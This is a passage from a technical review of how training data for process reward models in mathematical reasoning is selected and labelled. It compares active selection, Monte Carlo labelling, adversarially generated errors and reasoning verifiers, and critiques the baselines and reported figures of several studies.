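Training InternVL2.5-8B on the best 10% of the data gave an F1 of 65.46 on a benchmark of human step labels, compared with 65.12 for the full dataset and 62.86 for a random 10%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best 10% scored below the full dataset, but the best 25% roughly matched it (65.53 against 65.57), while a random 25% scored 64.44.

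Li and colleagues used a better-designed random baseline than ActPRM's. They trained a separate model on each random subset and shortened the learning-rate schedule to fit, so every model completed its schedule. The scores are still noisy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored more than 2 points lower when trained on a random 15% of the data than on a random 10%, so the 0.34-point lead of 10% of the data over the full set on the other model means very little.

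The data efficiency factor, which compares how much random and actively selected data give the same score, varies widely even with one selection rule, one dataset and one benchmark. A single number such as 2.6 would therefore describe it poorly. For InternVL2.5-8B, 5% of the data chosen by the rule did better than a random 50%, a factor of more than 10. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the chosen 5% roughly matched a random 25%, a factor of about 5, and the chosen 10% fell between a random 25% and a random 35%, a factor of about 3.

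The advantage was different again when the team used the PRMs to pick the best of 16 solutions. On three of four benchmarks, a PRM trained on a random quarter of the data matched or slightly beat one trained on all of it. A PRM trained on the actively selected quarter beat the one trained on the random quarter on all four benchmarks, by 0.8 to 1.6 points. But if the other three quarters of the data add almost nothing to best-of-N performance, there may be no meaningful estimate of how many random solutions would match the actively selected ones.

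As a control, Li and colleagues also built a quarter-sized subset by preferring solutions with both correct and incorrect steps. It scored 64.70, compared with 63.37 for a random quarter and 65.46 for the full rule, so including more mistakes accounted for nearly two thirds of the gain. OpenAI's active datasets also contained mostly wrong answers, by design. Part of the 2.6-fold gain may therefore come from labelling more wrong solutions, whether or not they were convincing. A series trained on randomly chosen wrong answers would separate the two effects, but Lightman and colleagues did not report one.

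None of this saves labels, because the rule uses the labels to choose what to keep. It does save training time, since the 10% subset matched full training after 50 updates instead of about 1,100. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), a biology study, also selects from data that is already labelled. It scores labels by how well several automatic labellers agree on the step and on similar steps. A PRM trained on 100,000 selected solutions slightly outperformed one trained on all 351,000, with an F1 of about 64.5 against 64.0. When a different model wrote the candidate solutions, however, the full dataset did better (70.6 against 68.4 and 69.7 for two selected subsets).

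Chan and colleagues' main comparison is hard to interpret without a baseline trained on 100,000 random examples. In the image study, training InternVL2.5-8B on a random quarter of the data gave about 86% of the improvement from training on all of it. Nearly matching the full dataset with a fraction of it may therefore reflect redundancy in the data more than good selection.

### Mixed results in preference learning

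Active selection has a less certain record in preference learning, where each label is a choice between two responses and no answer key exists.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active against random selection in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons between responses it has just written. The active rule picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs of responses it judged to differ most in quality. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters, several judges and three random seeds.

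Active selection brought little or no consistent benefit over random selection. When a strong open reward model judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version in 61.5% of comparisons after training with active selection and 60.9% after training with random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the figures were 66.4% for active selection and 85.1% for random selection. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection (181 seconds instead of 9).

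The exception was Gemma-2B with two of the weaker judges. Some runs under random selection collapsed, and the model lost an average of around 10 points of accuracy on general benchmarks. Active selection largely prevented this. Oh and colleagues see active selection as a way to reduce variance in fragile settings, but consider it too slow to recommend as a default.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report gains from a different rule. They estimate the difference in reward between the two responses in each pair, with a confidence interval, and query the pair whose interval would have to shrink most to exclude zero. A pair with an interval from 0.5 to 4.5 needs no query, because the first response is clearly better. An interval from −0.4 to 0.6 is much narrower but includes zero, so the preference is still open.

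In theory, the benefit can be large in a favourable case. Suppose there are d independent comparisons, all easy except one, where the difference is a small number ε. To get every preference right, a rule that spreads its queries almost evenly needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Most of the saving comes from not asking about the 99 easy comparisons once they are settled.

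On real preference data, the rule had higher average accuracy over 50 runs than random selection and four other active methods. It also tended to choose better responses in a best-of-8 test, although some confidence intervals included zero improvement.

The two studies do not really contradict each other. Oh and colleagues favoured pairs with a large apparent difference, while Zhao and Jun favoured pairs whose order was in doubt. Zhao and Jun trained only a linear layer on a frozen language model, which is close to the setting their theory describes. Oh and colleagues updated a model that was generating its own training data, where even random pairs may be informative. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active rule, and a better one might have performed better.

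### Does a known wrong answer help?

Active learning may help more with labelling mathematical steps than with comparing responses, but none of these studies tests this directly.

A reward model may be uncertain which of two responses is better because people are uncertain too. In that case, one more label adds little information, and in Zhao and Jun's analysis the number of labels needed to settle a near-tie grows as 1/ε². Selecting confident predictions instead is no better, because nobody can tell which of them are wrong until the pairs are labeled.

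In mathematics, a wrong final answer is by itself a sign that the PRM misjudged a step in a solution it scored highly. A competent labeller can usually identify that step, because judging whether a step is correct depends much less on taste than judging how good a response is.

ActPRM did better than random selection without using final answers to select. If that gain is real, active learning can work on steps without a known wrong answer, though having one could still make the benefit larger or more reliable.

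The hypothesis would be fairly cheap to test with a model as the labeller. Researchers could repeat OpenAI's small-scale experiment with two more series, one using the highest-scoring solutions regardless of final answer and the other using randomly chosen solutions with wrong answers. If the answer key matters as much as argued here, the first series should lose most of the advantage over uniform selection. If the second did nearly as well as the original rule, the benefit would come from selecting wrong answers, and how convincing they were would hardly matter.

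## Finding hard errors when models supply the labels

The OpenAI team carefully chose which solutions to label because a person needed several minutes for each. Other researchers soon had language models produce the step labels instead. These labels require computing time rather than wages, and more of them are wrong, so a selection rule is only worth using if it saves computation or improves the labels.

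### OmegaPRM and Monte Carlo labels

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) adapted the convincing wrong-answer rule for OmegaPRM, a Google DeepMind algorithm they introduced in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Like the image study by Li and colleagues, OmegaPRM uses Monte Carlo estimates as labels, but it samples eight continuations from each point instead of 16. If six of the eight reach the right answer, the estimate for the steps so far (the prefix) is 0.75. If none does, the prefix probably contains a mistake.

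Estimating every step of a 16-step solution this way takes 128 continuations. Only the first error matters, so OmegaPRM finds it by binary search. It starts by sampling continuations from the first eight steps. If at least one succeeds, the error must come later, and the algorithm tries the first twelve steps. If none succeeds, it tries the first four. Four checks, or 32 continuations, are enough to find the step.

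Each check also produces eight new continuations, and the wrong ones can be searched for errors in turn. OmegaPRM stores them all in a tree and ranks them by a score:

Q = α^(1 − MC) · β^(length/L)

MC is the Monte Carlo estimate for the prefix that the continuation starts from, and length is the continuation's length in tokens. Luo and colleagues set α to 0.5, β to 0.9 and L to 500.

A 500-token continuation with a wrong answer scores 0.5^0.125 · 0.9, or about 0.83, if it starts from a prefix where seven of eight attempts succeed. One of the same length, also with a wrong answer, scores 0.5^0.875 · 0.9, or about 0.49, if only one of eight attempts from its prefix succeeds. The length penalty is mild, since the first continuation would have to be nearly 3,000 tokens long to score as low as the second.

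The algorithm also adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited, equal to 0.125 · √(all visits)/(1 + visits to this prefix). After 25 visits, four of them to the promising prefix and none to the poor one, the total is 0.95 for the promising prefix and 1.12 for the poor one, so the algorithm selects the continuation from the poor prefix first.

"Convincing" means something different in OmegaPRM than in OpenAI's rule. In OpenAI's rule, the PRM gave the wrong solution a high score, so it must have misjudged a step. OmegaPRM collects its data before a PRM exists, and a high MC estimate means only that the generator usually succeeds from that prefix. The mistake that follows may be one that any PRM would catch.

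The score also gives low priority to convincing errors that the generator makes most of the time, even though a PRM may well need to learn about them. If seven of eight continuations misread a problem in the same way, the prefix has an MC of 0.125 and all seven go towards the back of the queue.

A better argument for the score is that it favours reliable labels. A prefix with seven successes is almost certainly sound, while a single success may come from a continuation that happened to repair an earlier mistake. The image study offers some indirect support. The quarter of the data chosen to favour mixed solutions trained a better PRM than the quarter with the lowest Monte Carlo estimates, although the two had similar shares of wrong steps (11.0% and 12.6%). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixed quarter having fewer steps labelled correct by luck.

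Luo and colleagues did not test the score separately. They call choosing continuations uniformly "obviously not an effective way", but report no run that does so. Their main reported gain is that OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labelled steps as brute force with the same computation, 15 million against 200,000. This gain is in the number of labels rather than in how much a PRM learns from them, and it comes from the binary search and the reuse of continuations as well as the selection. They then trained on a random tenth of those 15 million steps.

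The resulting PRM helped Gemini Pro solve 69.4% of the MATH-500 problems in a weighted vote over 64 solutions per problem. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6%, which is nine fewer problems, and one trained on brute-force Monte Carlo labels reached 67.2%. Gemini Pro also wrote the training solutions for OmegaPRM, whereas a version of GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K. That difference alone might explain the nine-problem gap.

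### Training a model to write convincing errors

Selection can only find errors that the generator makes. Another approach is to create errors deliberately. *StructReward* (2026) has a strong model rewrite exactly one step of a correct solution, so the location of the error is already known. A program then checks that only one step changed, but not that the new step is wrong. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) samples wrong answers from the model itself and, when a problem is too easy for the model to get wrong, swaps an operator or flips a sign. Neither method measures whether a PRM would accept the result.

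Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) put the PRM back into the loop in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. Their method, APRM, trains two models against each other. The generator takes a correct step from a worked MATH solution and rewrites it, and the PRM judges the new version. The generator's reward is:

- **+1** if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it
- **0** if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it
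- **−1** if the step is still correct

The PRM gets +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. This method is closer to OpenAI's idea than OmegaPRM is, because an error is rewarded only if it fools the current PRM.

In one of the paper's examples, the generator's errors become subtler during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. An odd first roll doubles the odd numbers on the die, and an even first roll halves the even numbers. The problem asks for the chance of a 2 on the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it worked out both cases correctly (2/6 and 1/6) but took their plain average, 1/4, even though the two cases are not equally likely. The correct answer is 2/9.

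The OpenAI team had found that repeatedly retraining the model that chose the solutions was unstable. To guard against instability, Juneja and colleagues make half of the PRM's training examples correct steps and half errors from both current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old mistakes. They also penalise both models for drifting from their starting points, reward varied output, and use an optimiser designed for two-player games. Removing the reward for variety and the special optimiser together lowered accuracy by about 7 points.

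They evaluated each PRM by letting it guide a separate solver model through five benchmarks. The main baselines were ReST-MCTS, which trains a PRM on data from a tree search, and a static set of difficult errors labelled "Hard Neg.", tested with two of the four solvers. Several of the averages printed in the paper do not match the benchmark scores beside them. For Gemma-3-27B, the printed averages put APRM 12.6 points ahead of ReST-MCTS, yet its largest lead on any single benchmark is 6.4 points. Recomputing plain averages from the five scores gives:

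| Solver | ReST-MCTS | Hard Neg. | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | not tested | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0 | not tested | 52.9 |

APRM's average lead over ReST-MCTS is then 2.3 points, not the 3.4 the paper reports. Its leads over Hard Neg. are 3.3 and 5.6 points.

The Hard Neg. comparison matters most here because it should show whether a PRM learns more from errors that adapt to it than from fixed ones. However, the paper doesn't explain how the team built that baseline, and it may be a weak one, since it did worse than ReST-MCTS with both solvers. With GPT-OSS-120B, more than half of APRM's lead over Hard Neg. comes from OlympiadBench (89.4 against 79.2), and the two score almost the same on MATH-500. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much adaptive selection adds.

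In APRM, an algorithm decides whether a rewritten step is wrong, mainly by comparing its formulas, numbers and wording with those of the original step. It could mark a valid step wrong for taking a different route. The generator would then receive +1 whenever the PRM rightly accepted the step, and training would push the PRM to reject good reasoning. OpenAI's labellers could correct a grading error, but nobody reads the steps in APRM. APRM agreed with human labels from PRM800K better than the baselines did, so the check must work to some extent.

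### Do PRMs give errors too much credit?

Agrawal and colleagues say some PRMs approve plausible errors because PRM800K contains too many correct steps (73.1% by their count). On PRMBench, a benchmark of errors in individual steps, the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of wrong ones. GenPRM-7B had the opposite tendency, recognising 52% of correct steps and 74% of wrong ones.

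Best-of-N is less accurate when the reward model accepts wrong solutions. Suppose a share p of solutions is correct, and the reward model accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones. The chance that an accepted solution is correct is then p/(p + (1 − p)α), however many solutions the model scores. With p at 0.3 and α at 0.2, this chance is 68%. Halving α raises it to 81%.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions is much less harmful, since it "only" means sampling more. This is true when α is zero, but in the example with α at 0.2, a model that also rejects half of the correct solutions has a ceiling of 52%. The calculation assumes yes-or-no verdicts, and a PRM that ranks solutions by a graded score can do better.

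OpenAI's selection rule caused little of the surplus of correct steps. A correct solution contains only correct steps, so labelling random solutions would probably have produced an even larger surplus. Selection could have increased it if convincing errors come later in a solution, but nobody has measured this.

The over-approval also appears without OpenAI's rule. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a study of errors in Monte Carlo labels, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main baseline in the criticism, learned from Monte Carlo estimates and a larger model's judgements. It also lists ProcessBench results for two PRMs built on the same 7-billion-parameter model. On the MATH problems, the PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K accepted 90% of correct solutions and located the first error in 48% of wrong ones. The PRM trained on an older Monte Carlo dataset accepted 97% of correct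 solutions but located the first error in only 19% of wrong ones. Some gap is expected, because locating an error is harder than accepting a correct solution, but it was much wider without the human labels.

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, PRISM, changes the training:

1. It pairs a correct and an incorrect next step after the same prefix, and trains the PRM to score the correct one higher. The loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function.
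2. It creates more incorrect steps by taking a later step from the same solution and offering it too early, such as the final root of a quadratic equation before the simplification that leads to it. This raises the number of pairs from about 26,000 to 220,000 without new human labels.
3. It trains on the pairs with the widest score gap first and moves on to closer ones. It discards pairs in which the PRM scores the incorrect step higher, because these are too difficult to learn from reliably.

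PRISM's last step is almost the reverse of OpenAI's rule. It discards pairs in which the PRM scores the wrong step higher, even though those pairs are the clearest evidence that the PRM is mistaken.

On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepted fell from 69% to 47%, while the share of correct steps it rejected rose from 4% to 13%. Agrawal and colleagues also report that best-of-N results improved, but the average F1 on ProcessBench fell from about 73.0 to 72.3. On olympiad problems, the PRM located more of the errors (58.5%, up from 54.6%) but accepted fewer of the correct solutions (72.6%, down from 85.5%). PRISM may therefore be better for best-of-N than for finding errors.

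### Synthetic labels that match human ones

Ding and colleagues compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones and found two kinds of labeling error. A label may place the mistake too early because a weak model fails to finish a correct prefix, or too late because a strong model repairs the mistake and still reaches the right answer. The Monte Carlo labels were most accurate on questions the model usually solved.

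They therefore label only wrong answers to such questions. This is similar to OmegaPRM's preference for promising prefixes, but it applies to whole questions, and the stated reason is that the labels are more reliable. They add correct answers to the same questions to the training set without checking them, because few contain errors and checking a ten-step solution would take 80 continuations.

SCAN also softens the labels for the two steps before the apparent error, because the real error is often nearby. It divides a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question and caps the result at 1. If half of the continuations from a step succeed and the model solves the question 80% of the time, the label is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

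With 101,000 samples labelled by a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, the PRM scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for the same base model trained on PRM800K. Adding labels from two more models, for 197,000 samples in all, raised this to 59.1. The average hides a large difference between easy and hard problems:

| Part of ProcessBench | F1 with PRM800K | F1 with 197,000 SCAN samples |
|---|---|---|
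| GSM8K (grade school) | 68.2 | 80.9 |
| MATH (high-school competition) | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 50.7 | 45.9 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 44.3 | 44.2 |

On OlympiadBench, the SCAN model accepted 48% of correct solutions, while the model trained on human labels accepted 87%. This is plausibly because SCAN learned from questions its small labelling models could already solve. In best-of-8 tests, the SCAN model scored slightly higher overall than the PRM800K model, at 70.1% against 69.3%. Synthetic labels can therefore replace human ones for much of this work, but the evidence is weakest on hard problems, where a PRM would be most useful.

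### A verifier that needs 1% of the labels

The PRMs discussed so far are classifiers that read a step and output a score. ThinkPRM, which Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reward Models That Think*, writes out its reasoning about each step before giving a verdict. It starts from a model that can already reason at length, so it has much less to learn from the labels.

The team generated training data by having QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K. They kept a written check only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, and stopped at 1,000 checks covering about 8,000 steps. On ProcessBench, a 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM trained on these checks scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a classifier built on the same base model and trained on all 712,000 labels.

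That is a reduction of about 89-fold in labels, but it doesn't measure the same thing as the 2.6-fold gain from active learning. ThinkPRM's gain comes mostly from the model's existing ability to check mathematics, and the training partly taught it to finish its checks and give verdicts in the right format. The team may also have consulted more than 8,000 labels, because that figure covers only the checks it kept, and rejecting the others required human labels too.

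More labels still helped ThinkPRM, which improved when its training set grew to 65,000 checks. Step labels also remained valuable for filtering. A larger set of 128,000 checks, filtered by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer, produced a much worse PRM. But if QwQ never judges a solution correctly, filtering removes all its checks of that solution, so the training data will tend to leave out the errors that QwQ misses.

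### Selection rule, label source or model type?

Someone building a PRM now should probably choose the type of model and the source of the labels first. Ding and colleagues list ProcessBench results in which PRMs of about the same size scored 28.9 with older Monte Carlo labels, 56.5 with PRM800K, and 73.5 with Monte Carlo labels plus a larger model's judgements. These datasets also differ in size and other ways, but the gaps are far larger than the 3.3 points by which ActPRM's uncertainty-based selection beat random selection.

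A sensible first step is to have people label a few hundred solutions from the intended generator, including hard problems, and test an existing reasoning model on them. If the model finds the errors reliably, it can serve as the PRM or label training data for one that takes less compute to run. Further human labeling is then most useful on the kinds of problem where the model fails.

Looking for convincing wrong answers makes sense when the labeller is a person or a model much stronger than the PRM, because they can find the mistake that the PRM missed. If the labeller is no better than the PRM, the two may well miss the same errors, and this method will then collect wrong labels. With Monte Carlo labels from a modest model, it is safer to choose wrong answers to questions that the model usually solves, and to have a person check a sample.

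The rule is also harder to apply to a PRM that writes out its reasoning. Khalifa and colleagues note that its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which could leave many wrong solutions with nearly equal high scores. Each check takes roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so ranking 1,000 candidates per problem, as OpenAI did in its small-scale experiment, would use roughly one to five million tokens per problem before labelling begins. A classifier that needs less compute could do the ranking instead, but the wrong solutions it scores highly may not be the ones that the PRM in training scores highly.
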